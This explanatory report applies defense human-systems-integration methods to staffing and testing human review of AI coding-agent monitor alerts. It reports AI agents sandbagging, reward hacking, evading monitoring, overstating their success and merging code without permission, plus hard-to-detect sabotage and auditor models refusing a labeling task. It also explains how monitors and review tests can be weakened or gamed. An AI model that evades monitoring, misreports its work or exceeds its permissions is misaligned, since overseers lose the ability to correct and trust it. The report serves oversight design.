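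Under the framework, monitoring requires overseers to have the right information, notice the relevant signs in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they must also be capable of acting, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so, and they must have a suitable action available with acceptable drawbacks.

These conditions help distinguish failures that look alike. At OpenAI, the leaders of the July response lacked the right information, while the responders on 27 June had it but misinterpreted it.

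Gaube and colleagues also distinguish at least three layers of oversight. Some people act on individual outputs in real time, others look for patterns over longer periods and change the system, and a third group enforces laws and contracts. The hypothetical developer might handle every alert correctly and still need someone to review a month of closed alerts together to look for patterns.

The researchers turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps in a written oversight plan, but the researchers did not measure whether it makes oversight more effective. They also accept that overseeing systems of many interacting agents in real time may be infeasible, and that such systems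 might need limits built in before deployment.

People also need to know which part of the work is theirs. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every grade, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer explanation of their role and more information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. The workshops were small and studied participants' preferences without measuring which design caught the most errors.

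In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory start from military systems and draw on the work of a NATO research group. They describe human control in terms of six things a person can have to varying degrees: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behavior, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. The Patriot crews lacked most of these to some extent, even though they could formally stop a shot.

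Boardman and McNeish argue that supervision during use is sometimes impossible because the systems are too fast or too numerous. People must then exercise control earlier. Political and military leaders set policy, and designers allocate functions and write requirements. Testers check whether people will really have control in the intended conditions, and trainers prepare operators for the system's limits. Commanders decide where and for how long to use the system. After each use, people hold a debrief to check for lost control or unexpected behavior, which matters most when the system is new or its model has been retrained.

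This suits the invented developer, whose staff could never read 2 million sessions a day. Most human control over its agents has to come from earlier decisions about what the agents may access, which actions software will block, and what will trigger an alert.

### Critical tasks for the alert-review team

The table lists six critical tasks for the invented team. The time limits are also invented.

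| Task | Trigger | Information needed | Time available | Authority required | Consequence of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an alert | The monitor flags a session | The full session, the agent's instructions and access, and related alerts | 15 minutes | Close the alert or escalate it | A harmful session passes as normal work |
| Stop an agent | The reviewer suspects harm, or cannot rule it out in 15 minutes | What the agent is doing now, and what stopping it would disrupt | 5 minutes | Stop any session without the owner's consent | Damage spreads while staff debate |
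| Connect related alerts | A familiar pattern reappears, or a shift ends | Closed alerts and other teams' reports, in searchable form | The same shift | Reopen alerts and get answers from other teams | Several minor alerts hide one serious problem |
| Warn those affected | A reviewer confirms that an agent acted outside its limits | Which systems and people it reached, and whom to contact | 30 minutes inside the company, one day outside | Page senior staff and have the company notify outsiders | Others cannot protect themselves |
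| Notice a monitor failure | Alerts fall sharply, or a sample of unflagged sessions contains a harmful one | The number of sessions run and read, and the sampled sessions | 1 hour | Halt new sessions | The company mistakes a lack of alerts for safety |
| Approve a restart | A team asks to resume stopped work | The cause, the repair and evidence that the repair works | No deadline | Refuse | The same behavior resumes |

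OpenAI faced the last of these tasks when it resumed its evaluations on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

The table omits some useful work because mistakes in it do less immediate harm. For example, reviewers might label closed alerts to help engineers improve the monitor, but other staff could correct a wrong label later.

Setting out the tasks this way exposes two problems with the invented design. First, an alert may wait in the queue before its 15-minute review begins, which is too slow for agents that act as fast as those in the Hugging Face incident. Second, people who approve many harmless alerts tend to stop looking closely, so faster reading would not reliably solve the delay. The developer could instead have software pause the session whenever the monitor raises a severe alert and let the reviewer decide whether to restart it.

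The other problem is who has the authority to halt new sessions. A developer is unlikely to let an ordinary reviewer do so company-wide, but reaching a senior manager at night may take more than an hour. The engineers would have to return to function allocation and either put someone with that authority on every shift or have software block new sessions whenever the monitor stops reading them. The software would detect an outage, but it would not detect that a working monitor was missing harmful sessions, so people would still have to check the sample.

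## Writing a human-performance requirement that can be tested

Suppose the invented developer's safety plan covers the first critical task on its list, judging an alert, with the sentence "a human reviews serious alerts". A reviewer who opens an alert, glances at it and closes it ten seconds later has complied. The plan doesn't specify who reviews the alerts, which alerts are serious, how soon the review must happen or how often the reviewer has to be right, so the team could not fail any test of it.

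A human-performance requirement is a testable statement of how well people must do a task with the system under stated conditions. Defense programs usually give it two values, a threshold (the minimum acceptable) and an objective (the target).

### The Air Force's format

Simpkiss (2009), in *Human Systems Integration Requirements Pocket Guide*, explains how to write such requirements for the Air Force. The guide starts from a practical warning: contractors build what the requirements describe, even when the requirements are vague or leave out what users need. A good requirement has eight characteristics:

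- Measurable: testers can put a number on it, repeat the measurement and verify the result.
- Attainable: the program can achieve it and afford it.
- Necessary: it meets an operational need that officials have validated.
- Correct: it is accurate and goes back to a gap that earlier analysis found.
- Unambiguous: a layperson can understand it.
- Orderly: users have decided its priority.
- Organized: a reader can trace it from the overall strategy down to the task.
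- Results-oriented: it describes what the system must achieve and leaves the design open.

Each requirement has a title, which includes its rank, and five fields. The discussion explains what the requirement covers and why it is included. The threshold is a "shall" statement and the objective is a "should" statement. Simpkiss defines the objective as the value beyond which better performance would bring no further military benefit. The rationale explains why the threshold and objective values matter in operation, and the analytical references cite the studies behind them, with page numbers if possible.

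The guide's worked example is a display that troops wear on patrol behind enemy lines. Operators must be able to read it by day and night with their heads up, and at night it must emit no light visible to someone 10 to 50 meters away. According to the rationale, the display's light hardly matters beyond 50 meters because the operators' night-vision goggles already give off light out to that range, and operators have orders to stop using the device when someone is closer than 10 meters. Anyone who wanted to change the 10-meter figure would therefore know to check that order first.

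The example is weaker as a requirement for human performance. Its numbers describe the light from the display, but it sets no error rate, time limit or minimum share of operators for "able to read". The threshold combines demands for reading, concealment and head position, although Simpkiss warns against compound requirements. It is also hard to tell how the objective improves on the threshold. Yet a council of senior officers had approved this requirement, and Simpkiss chose it as a model, so even careful writers may find it easier to set numbers for the equipment than for the person using it.

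Some of the guide's other sample requirements measure human performance. One gives a maintainer 30 minutes to complete a repair, with an objective of 10 minutes. Another covers flight gear that helps aircrew withstand acceleration. Wearers go through a fixed series of increasingly strong accelerations, without tensing their muscles, until their vision dims. They must average at least 85 seconds out of a possible 105.

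Simpkiss also suggests replacements for words that sound like requirements but cannot be tested. Instead of "comfort", a writer should describe how discomfort would harm performance, for example by restricting movement. "Minimize" should be replaced with a specific limit, and "as good as the old system" with the old system's measured value. Workload can be expressed as an error rate, a completion time or a number of false positives. A developer could replace phrases such as "meaningful oversight" and "timely review" in the same way.

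### Why rank matters

The title of the display requirement marks it as a key performance parameter, the highest of four ranks. For each rank, the table gives an invented example of a requirement for the alert-review team.

| Rank | What belongs there | Has a threshold? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key performance parameter | The characteristics most critical to the mission | Yes | Reviewers escalate serious cases correctly and in time |
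| Key system attribute | Characteristics that are crucial in supporting a key parameter | Yes | The review tool opens a full session within 10 seconds |
| Additional performance attribute | Other characteristics worth measuring | Yes | New reviewers reach the required standard within 40 hours of training |
| Other system attributes | Considerations that nobody has directly quantified | No | Reviewers have a reasonable workload and an easy-to-use screen |

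These ranks come from the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the Defense Department's former process for approving joint requirements. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCIDS Manual* (2018), officials had to reconsider whether a weapon that fell below a threshold was still useful for its mission, but the weapon did not automatically fail. Between the threshold and the objective, the program manager could trade one characteristic against another without new approval. *Key Performance Parameter*, an entry on the defense acquisition reference site AcqNotes, adds that performance above the objective does not justify its extra cost. The site's *Key System Attributes* entry places the second rank just below the key parameters and says it also has threshold and objective values.

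The manual listed HSI considerations with "a major impact on system effectiveness and suitability" under other system attributes. Simpkiss also puts human considerations not covered elsewhere in this group, and tells writers to leave out thresholds and objectives there. A mention is usually enough detail. So a human problem could be serious enough to make a weapon ineffective and still be placed in the one group that has no threshold to test against.

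The guide's samples follow this pattern. Most samples with numbers come from the section for the three measured ranks. In the later sections, a typical sample requires an interface to allow "timely, accurate and successful navigation", and another requires each crew member to do the mission "without experiencing task saturation". Neither gives a figure to test against.

Under these rules, writers could still give a human requirement a higher rank. Simpkiss discourages them from treating "HSI requirements" as a separate kind and wants them to look for the human side of every requirement. The guide also expects later technical documents to give more detail on the leftover considerations, and there a contractor might still have to meet a numerical requirement. But someone had to argue for that number, because none of the four parameters that the 2018 manual made mandatory (energy, system survivability,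 force protection and sustainment) directly covered how well people do their jobs.

Protection from harm could reach the top rank more easily. According to the Department of Defense briefing slide *Defense Acquisition System / AAF / JCIDS*, the 2021 manual still listed HSI under other system attributes but counted two HSI domains, survivability and safety, as contributing to the force protection parameter.

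The department has since decided to abolish the whole system. Its *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* ordered the withdrawal of the JCIDS manuals within 120 days and left each service to determine its own requirements, so the services may keep the four ranks or drop them. The same problem can arise in any plan that has numbers in one section and general remarks in another. An AI developer could easily set a figure for its monitor's coverage, as OpenAI did when it reported 99.9 percent, but write only a general paragraph about adequate support for its reviewers.

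It helps to involve someone who understands human performance while the requirements can still be changed. *An Acquisition Approach to Adopting Human Systems Integration in the Railroad Industry* (Melnik, Roth and colleagues, 2018) recommends that HSI specialists write the relevant requirements, or at least review, edit and approve them. It warns that once a requirement is final, a specialist can do little to fix it during testing.

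Melnik and colleagues also supply "shall" statements for railroads to put in their contracts, each with questions for checking whether the supplier has complied. Many govern the supplier's process, such as by requiring HSI specialists to join design reviews. The argument is that detailed standards for displays and controls cover only existing technology and need regular updating, whereas a sound process can also handle new equipment. This is attractive for AI developers, whose tools change quickly. But a supplier could hold every review and still deliver a cab display that drivers misread, so contracts need performance figures as well as process rules.

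### A method for AI oversight requirements

Developers have to notice that a requirement is missing before they can quantify it. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding missing requirements in software that contains generative AI by looking for "responsibility gaps". These are cases where nobody can properly answer for what the system does, often because the person nominally in charge lacks control over it or cannot understand it.

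In this method, analysts first describe the system by how often people can intervene and how much of its reasoning they can see. They then describe each human role by its authority and by how the person interacts with the system. Finally, they compare each role with the system to look for mismatches, and turn any they find into requirements for the software and for the people.

Mao and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant that revises contracts at a law firm. It works mostly on its own and reveals little of its reasoning. A paralegal approves its changes, and a senior lawyer supervises. In their analysis, the paralegal is accountable for changes that he or she has no good way to check. They derive three requirements: the assistant shall display its sources, its confidence and a short explanation; the paralegal shall verify that "adequate evidence" supports each change; and the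 senior lawyer shall audit the logs periodically.

The first of these is an improvement because it gives the paralegal something to check, but none of them includes a number. The firm would still have to decide what evidence is adequate, how often to audit, and what share of bad changes the paralegal must catch. A paralegal who missed half the bad changes could plausibly claim to have met the requirement.

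The researchers tested the method on 24 people, 17 of them computer science students. Each participant wrote requirements for two hospital systems, using an established method for the first and adding the new steps for the second. The second task took about a minute and a half longer on average, at just under 31 minutes. Participants generally agreed that the new approach was better overall, with a mean rating of 4.33 out of 5.

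Two experts then rated the requirements without knowing which method had produced them. The new approach scored higher on six of seven items. Consistency rose from 3.67 to 4.46 on a five-point scale, as did the clarity of the documented links between requirements and their reasons. Most other changes were small. Overall quality rose by 0.17 and completeness by 0.04, while a second measure of traceability, for the steps of the reasoning, fell by 0.08.

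Practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone used the established method first. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tried the new method on a real industrial project. More important here, the experts did not rate whether a tester could verify the requirements, although the paper lists verifiability among the qualities in the international standard it follows. The study is therefore modest evidence that the new method produces better-organized requirements. It did not measure whether overseers working under those requirements catch more errors.

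### Rewriting the alert requirement

The invented developer could use that method to decide what to require of its reviewers, and the Air Force's format to write it down. Its sentence about serious alerts might become the following, in which all the numbers are invented:

- Title: Escalation of serious alerts (key performance parameter).
- Discussion: The monitor raises about 400 alerts a day. A few may involve serious harm, and reviewers must pass these to an incident responder who has the authority to act.
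- Threshold: Trained on-call reviewers shall correctly escalate at least 90 percent of seeded serious cases within 60 minutes, with alerts arriving at twice the average rate.
- Objective: Under the same conditions, they should correctly escalate 99 percent within 10 minutes.
- Rationale: The company's reasons for choosing 90 percent, 60 minutes and the doubled rate.
- Analytical references: The incident reports, monitor tests and timing trials behind those reasons.

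A seeded case is a known problem that testers place among ordinary work to see whether reviewers catch it. Testers need seeded cases because nobody knows how many serious sessions reviewers wrongly close in ordinary work.

"Trained on-call reviewers" means the people who will be on shift, including at night, not the engineers who designed the monitor. The 60 minutes start when the monitor raises the alert, so an alert that takes 15 minutes to review can wait in the queue for at most 45 minutes. The doubled rate is 800 alerts a day, or roughly one every two minutes, which might happen if the company released a faulty version of the agent. A case counts as a success only if the reviewer is both right and on time, so the requirement produces a single score for accuracy and speed.

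The review itself takes longer than the 10-minute objective, so the developer could not meet the objective by hiring more people. Engineers would have to build a tool that lets reviewers recognize a serious session much faster, or have software make part of the judgment. If neither is realistic, the objective is not attainable, as the guide requires it to be, and the developer should change it.

Reviewers could also score 100 percent on this requirement by escalating every alert, which would send the incident responders all 800 alerts a day. The developer needs a second requirement that reviewers shall escalate no more than 2 percent of harmless alerts and should escalate no more than 0.5 percent. At the doubled rate, 2 percent is about 16 false escalations a day, which would fill one eight-hour shift if each took a responder half an hour.

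Reviewers must meet both limits in the same test. If the developer tested each limit separately, reviewers could pass the first by escalating at the slightest doubt and the second by escalating almost nothing.

Conditions will sometimes be worse than those in the test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told requirement writers to set separate values for conditions in which lower performance would be acceptable. For example, the developer might accept 80 percent within 60 minutes when alerts reach three times the average. Setting these values beforehand is better than letting the team decide after a bad day that it was exceptional.

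### Choosing the numbers and preventing gaming

The developer has to justify the 90 percent threshold in the rationale. One way is to work backward from the share of harmful sessions it wants to catch. If the monitor flags 60 percent of harmful sessions, as in the earlier example, reviewers have to be right about 83 percent of those flagged to catch half of all harmful sessions. A threshold of 90 percent brings the total to 54 percent, which leaves a small margin.

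Because 40 percent of harmful sessions never reach the reviewers, even perfect reviewers would catch only 60 percent. If the company wants to catch 80 percent, it needs a separate requirement for the monitor. Writing the rationale carefully would reveal this before the company spent money on more reviewers.

The 60-minute limit also depends on an assumption, because an hour would be much too slow for agents as fast as those in the Hugging Face incident unless software had already paused the session. If the developer is relying on an automatic pause, the rationale should state this, so that an engineer who later wants to remove the pause knows the time limit depends on it.

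Even a well-reasoned requirement can be gamed. The testers might seed only obvious cases, or cases that reviewers recognize from training. A manager might schedule the best reviewers for the test, much as the Army's testers picked able gunners for the Stinger trials. Someone could narrow the definition of "serious" until it covered only the cases the team handles well. Engineers could make the monitor less sensitive, which would lower the average alert rate and so make the test easier, because it runs at twice that rate.

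The developer can prevent much of this by wording the requirement precisely. It can write "800 alerts a day" instead of "twice the average rate", define a serious case, and state when the clock starts. It can also have someone outside the review team choose the test cases, including unfamiliar ones, and can run the test on randomly chosen shifts. The test should include enough cases to distinguish a score of 90 percent from one of 80 percent.

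Setting the threshold too low is harder to prevent. A developer could measure its current team, find that it catches 70 percent of seeded cases, and adopt 70 percent as the minimum. Parts of the guide encourage this, since Simpkiss wants requirements to be attainable and no higher than they realistically need to be. That advice is sensible for a weapons program, where an excessive requirement can waste a great deal of money, but an AI developer could use it as an excuse to require only what its team already does.

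Requiring a rationale discourages teams from setting the requirement at whatever level they already achieve, because the rationale must explain why the number matters in operation. "Our reviewers already achieve 70 percent" doesn't justify missing the other 30 percent of serious cases. But a writer can still choose a convenient number and find a respectable reason for it later. How many missed cases a company should tolerate is partly a judgment about acceptable harm, which timing trials can't settle. The rationale therefore helps only if the person who approves the requirement reads it and is prepared to reject it.

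## Estimating how many people are needed, and with what skills

The hypothetical developer now has a requirement for its reviewers to meet on a day with 800 alerts. It still has to work out how many reviewers it needs and what sort of people could do the job. To answer such questions, defense programs make linked forecasts of manpower, personnel and training.

### Who will be available

A personnel forecast starts with a target audience description, which profiles the people a service expects to have when the weapon is ready. It covers their number, existing skills, aptitude scores, physical limits and security clearances. Under guidance from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the program manager prepares the description with the service's personnel staff, and HSI specialists check whether recruiting trends or policy changes could alter that population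 over the system's life.

The manager then compares these people with what the job requires. If a critical task needs more aptitude than they have, the manager can simplify the design or recommend that the service look for different skills. The Office of the Under Secretary wants designers to stay within the expected users' abilities as far as possible. It also wants programs to test with a representative sample of those users. The Army did not do this in the Stinger trials, for which it picked able gunners.

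For the invented team, the description might call for two years of programming experience, permission to read the company's confidential code, and enough confidence to stop a senior engineer's session at three in the morning. The developer would have to find out how many such people it could hire. The supply may shrink because coding agents now do much of the work that junior programmers used to learn from. The engineers who build the agents might be the quickest reviewers, but they are expensive and have an interest in keeping the agents running.

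The developer also needs this description to interpret its training requirement that new reviewers reach the standard within 40 hours. Forty hours might be plenty for a former security engineer but far too little for someone who has never read code.

Each armed service writes a training plan for a new system and updates it whenever the system changes significantly. The Office of the Under Secretary warns managers not to underestimate the effect of new technology on its users or overestimate the manufacturer's ability to produce the training. It also recommends studying which skills people lose fastest. An AI developer would have to set aside staff time to retrain its reviewers often, since each new model may misbehave in ways they have not seen.

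### Turning tasks into a headcount

To estimate manpower, analysts list the tasks, how often each comes up, how long it takes and the conditions under which people do it. From this they calculate how many military, civilian and contract staff the system needs. The program has to use a method that others can check, and the officials who write the requirements are supposed to record their manpower assumptions.

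The result feeds into the life-cycle cost estimate. According to *Navy Shipbuilding*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, this estimate includes the cost of the crew as well as of building and maintaining the ship. According to GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003), operating and support costs make up about 65 percent of a ship's lifetime cost, and personnel account for half of those costs. Navy analyses also found that decisions made by the second acquisition milestone fix roughly 85 percent of the lifetime cost, although the Navy has spent less than 10 percent of it by then.

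A simple manpower estimate multiplies the number of tasks by the average time each one takes. This misses the times when several tasks arrive at once, so the Army also simulates the work. Its best-known tool for this is IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool), which the Army Research Laboratory developed.

An analyst using IMPRINT describes a mission as a network of tasks. For each task, the analyst specifies who does it, how long it usually takes, how much that time varies and how likely the person is to fail. They also specify what happens after a failure, such as repeating the task or abandoning the mission, and rate how heavily the task loads the person's eyes, ears, mind and hands. To estimate how many maintenance staff are needed, the analyst enters how often parts break and how long repairs take.

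The software then runs the mission many times, drawing a new duration and outcome for each task from the ranges the analyst gave. It adds up the demands on each person as the mission proceeds. The results show how often the crew finishes in time, when somebody is overloaded and how many hours of maintenance the system needs. The analyst can remove a crew member, reassign the tasks and run the mission again before anyone has built the equipment.

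The accuracy of these results depends on the inputs. If the weapon does not exist yet, the task times come from older equipment or from experts' guesses. Adding up ratings for eyes and hands is also a rough way to measure strain. Analysts can also forget to include tasks in the simulation. The early workload studies for the Stinger, for example, left out some of the gunner's tasks.

### The sum for the alert-review team

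The invented team's 400 daily alerts take 100 hours to review. Suppose each reviewer can spend 5 hours of an eight-hour shift on reviews and needs the rest for breaks, handovers and written reports. Twenty people could then review every alert only if nobody ever had to wait for one and no day was busier than average. In practice, the queue would grow, because a day with 440 alerts would leave 40 unreviewed and the team would have no spare time on an average day to clear them.

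The developer should therefore plan to use only part of the available time. If it plans to use 80 percent, it needs 25 people on duty, who could handle up to 500 alerts on a busy day. If each person works five days a week, covering all seven days takes 35 employees. If leave, sickness and training take up one working day in six, the total rises to 42. At an invented cost of $200,000 a year per person, that is $8.4 million a year, which the developer should include in the budget for the coding agents.

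If the number of sessions quadruples and nothing else changes, the developer needs 100 people on duty and 140 employees, before allowing for leave and training. Engineers might add those sessions within weeks, but the developer could hardly hire and train 105 more reviewers that quickly.

Even on an ordinary day, 25 people may not be enough to meet the 60-minute limit. Spread over 24 hours, they provide about five reviewers at any moment. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely around 15 minutes, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 11 minutes. About 5 percent of alerts wait more than 45 minutes, which leaves too little time for a typical review. Adding a sixth reviewer at all hours would cut that share to about 0.1 percent but require about five more people on duty each day. Real waits would probably be longer, because one faulty version of an agent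 can set off many alerts at once. A simulation could include these bunches of alerts.

The requirement is even harder to meet because it also applies at 800 alerts a day. That is about 33 alerts an hour, and five reviewers can handle only 20. A little over an hour into such a day, new alerts would wait more than 45 minutes. The developer would need about 50 people on duty, or a reserve of trained engineers it could call in at once.

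The developer could instead reduce the work. The table compares some options with the original plan, assuming 80 percent utilization and before allowing for leave and training.

| Situation | Review hours a day | People on duty | Employees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan: 400 alerts, 15 minutes each | 100 | 25 | 35 | Waits grow when alerts arrive in bunches |
| Four times as many sessions | 400 | 100 | 140 | Growth in sessions outpaces hiring |
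| Half as many alerts per session | 50 | 13 | 18 | The monitor ignores sessions it used to flag |
| Reviews take 10 minutes | 67 | 17 | 24 | Reviewers skip evidence |

The Stinger arithmetic shows how the last two options could reduce the share of harmful sessions the company catches. With the original monitor, which flags 60 percent of harmful sessions, and reviewers who just meet the 90 percent threshold, the company catches 54 percent. If engineers halve the alerts by making the monitor less sensitive, and it then flags only 50 percent of harmful sessions, the company catches 45 percent. It also catches 45 percent if it keeps the original monitor but hurried reviewers judge only 75 percent of cases correctly. Either way, the company saves money at once, and it learns that it is catching fewer harmful sessions only if it tests the system with sessions it knows to be harmful.

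Some cases also need far more than 15 minutes. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that auditors could not reliably tell sabotaged work from honest work after 90 minutes.

A more accurate monitor or a clearer screen could save time without making the team miss more problems. However, the developer should test any such improvement before relying on it to reduce planned staffing.

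### Two ships built for small crews

The US Navy counted on untested savings when it planned the DD(X) destroyer, which became the Zumwalt class. It initially aimed for a crew of 95, compared with 365 on the older Arleigh Burke destroyers. The formal requirement, a key performance parameter, allowed a crew of 95 to 150. GAO calculated that a crew of 150 would save about $600 million per ship over 35 years, or roughly $80,000 a year for each sailor cut.

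Some of the planned crew reductions relied on simple changes, such as rooms without corners, which are easier to clean, and shore offices to handle administration. Others depended on immature technology for controlling damage and running the ship's computers. When the Navy restructured the program in 2001 to reduce risk, it relaxed the crew size target to between 125 and 175 for the first group of ships.

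The Navy later raised the basic crew by 17, to 147, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Manning Up the DDG-1000 Zumwalt*. The program manager said the propulsion plant and the computer networks needed more people. With the helicopter crew, the total came to 175, the top of the relaxed range. The computers were one of the areas where the Navy had relied on immature technology.

The crew of 175 is still less than half the size of the older destroyer's. But the basic crew alone is about 55 percent larger than the original goal, and nobody has finished testing whether it is large enough. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, expects the ship's initial operational testing to continue into fiscal year 2027. The Navy planned to leave much of the maintenance to contractors on shore. If it could not fund them, the small crew would have to do that work too.

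The Navy planned an even smaller crew for the Littoral Combat Ship, a fast warship for coastal waters. The plan called for a core crew of 40, plus separate teams for the aircraft and for each mission's equipment. The Navy added ten sailors for the first ship's deployment to Singapore in 2013, and 50 became the normal core crew. Congress's auditors reported in 2014 that, even with the extra people, sailors on that deployment slept about six hours a day, against a Navy standard of eight. In 2016, the Navy decided to merge the core crew and the mission team into one crew of about 70. The rise from 40 to 70 overstates the growth, because the 70 includes people the Navy had previously counted separately.

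The Navy also cut crews on its older ships, starting in 2001, under an initiative called "optimal manning". In 2010 it concluded that the cuts had harmed the ships' readiness and began to reverse them. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that higher maintenance costs had offset the savings on personnel. Smaller crews were only one possible cause of the higher costs, since deployments had also become longer, and GAO did not separate their effects.

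One reason the Navy underestimated how many sailors its ships needed was its standard workweek, the number of hours it assumed a sailor had for productive work. GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) describes a Navy study in which sailors worked up to 20 hours a week more than they were supposed to, not counting training and some other duties. The Navy had also left the work sailors do in port out of its estimates. Two Navy ships, including the destroyer USS John McCain, were in collisions that same year, and GAO later reported that the Navy had found overwork, fatigue and poor training among the causes.

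The Navy revised its workweek in 2019. With this and other updated figures, it calculated that an Arleigh Burke destroyer needed 32 more sailors, an increase of about 10 percent. The estimate rose because the Navy made more realistic assumptions about the ship's workload and how sailors spend their time, not because the ship had a new mission.

The 5 hours of review per shift in the invented example are the same sort of assumption. If reviewers can manage only 4, because handovers run long or they have to chase engineers for explanations, the team needs 32 people on duty instead of 25, and 44 employees instead of 35. The developer could measure the actual review hours in a trial of a few weeks before using the agents more widely.

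The Office of the Under Secretary advises managers to have another design ready if they are relying heavily on new technology to reduce staffing, in case the technology doesn't work as well as expected. For an AI developer, the alternative might be to cap the number of sessions until it has enough reviewers, which would be much easier than adding bunks to a finished ship.

### How many alerts to expect

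The number of alerts is the most uncertain figure in the hypothetical developer's calculation. It depends on how often the agents misbehave and how often the monitor flags harmless sessions.

METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, collected nearly 11,000 records of agent runs to test monitors, and published about 7,200 of them. Reviewers had checked about a quarter of the full collection. On the checked records, the best AI monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the harmless ones. METR considered such monitors useful if somebody has time to review the false alarms.

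A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same 5 percent false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) and about 80 percent of the sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Catching more bad runs meant accepting more false alarms. Hall and Thompson concluded that the models were very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but unsuitable where a company has to catch nearly every case.

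At 2 million sessions a day, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would produce about 100,000 false alarms, and the developer would need 6,250 people on duty to review them. The example's rate of one alert in 5,000 sessions therefore requires a monitor that raises false alarms at least 250 times less often. Engineers can set a monitor to be that strict, and OpenAI's internal monitor raised even fewer alerts per session in its first months. But a stricter monitor misses more of the behavior it should flag, and METR found that monitors have significant room for improvement when a company can accept only very few false alarms.

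Performance could be worse on real misbehavior than in these tests. METR created most of its sandbagging examples by instructing a model to underperform and then editing mentions of the instruction out of the model's reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious, and that agents might use subtler methods.

Real misbehavior may also be too common for people to review all of it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 percent of them and severe cases of overstating success in about as many. Some agents, for example, merged code into a project's main version without permission. If the invented developer's agents behaved the same way, each problem would occur in about 40,000 sessions a day. The rates may not carry over to another company's agents and tasks, but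 they are a hundred times the example's alert rate. Before it can forecast its staffing, the developer has to decide which kinds of misbehavior a person must see and which it will leave to software.

A second AI system could sort the alerts before people see them, but the developer must plan its capacity too. According to Hall and Thompson, METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to investigate the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts and a large collection of message-board fragments. METR had to ask OpenAI several times to raise its usage limits, and it warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable. In their own study, Hall and Thompson tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, but both models refused to label the records when given METR's original prompt. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked. A developer that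 expects its next model to sort alerts should test it on the real task before deciding how many people to hire.

### Approval fatigue

The calculation so far assumes that a reviewer checks the last alert of the day as carefully as the first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is unrealistic. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They also argue that long use of AI systems weakens the skills needed for oversight, much as Bainbridge feared for the operators of automated plants.

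If they are right, a developer cannot make up for a shortage of reviewers by giving each one more alerts, and cannot take faster reviews as a sign of progress. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that become shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex. Either pattern may mean the reviewer's attention is fading. A manager could misread the same figures and reduce the team, since the average review would take less than 15 minutes.

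Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. Reviewers should regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep the expertise they need to judge it. Employers should drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny. They can also plant known errors, like the seeded cases in the invented requirement, and give a reviewer who misses one a break, a different task or more training.

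The position paper does not measure how much these remedies improve the oversight of AI agents. Much of its evidence concerns people who use an agent for their own work and have to approve its actions. Dedicated reviewers have no deadlines that depend on the agent, so they may have less reason to approve actions without checking them carefully, but they see many more alerts. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to judge reviewers' performance. Reviewers who know that the company tracks their review times could also leave a finished case open for a few extra minutes.

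The developer can estimate how much time the remedies would take. Twenty seeded cases a day would add 5 hours of review. Half a day a week of programming without AI would take up a tenth of each reviewer's working time. Together, they would raise the team from 35 employees to about 41, not counting leave and other training. If the developer leaves this time out of its estimate, supervisors will have to choose between running the exercises and clearing the queue whenever alerts pile up.

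## Tracing requirements through design changes

The hypothetical developer's staffing plan depends on the number of sessions, the monitor's sensitivity and the length of each review, none of which the review team controls. If any of these changes, the plan can become wrong without the team knowing. Defense programs try to prevent this through traceability, which means documenting how each requirement links to the reason for it, the design feature that meets it and the test that checks it.

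Section 4.7.1 of the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-46855A* requires the contractor to document each human requirement from the analysis that identified it, through the design that implements it, to the test that verifies it. The contractor must do this "in a timely manner", so it should not reconstruct the whole chain just before the final review. The contractor must also keep the supporting material, including the reasons for its decisions, and make it available to the buyer for reviews, audits and tests.

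People can follow the links in either direction. A safety officer can start from a hazard and check whether anyone has tested the protection against it. An engineer who finds the automatic pause annoying can start from that feature and see that the reviewers' 60-minute limit depends on it. Tracing helps people find what a change affects, but a complete chain may still connect a low threshold to an easy test, so they have to judge separately whether the requirement is good enough.

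### The records and who keeps them

The contractor keeps most of the records, and the program manager keeps the register of risks.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| HSI plan | The program manager, with a more detailed plan from the contractor | Who will do the work on human performance, and when |
| Task analyses | The contractor | The critical tasks and what people need to perform them |
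| Design approach documents, one for operators and one for maintainers | The contractor | The features that meet each requirement, and the reasons for them |
| Risk register | The program manager, with entries from the contractor | What could go wrong and what the program is doing about it |
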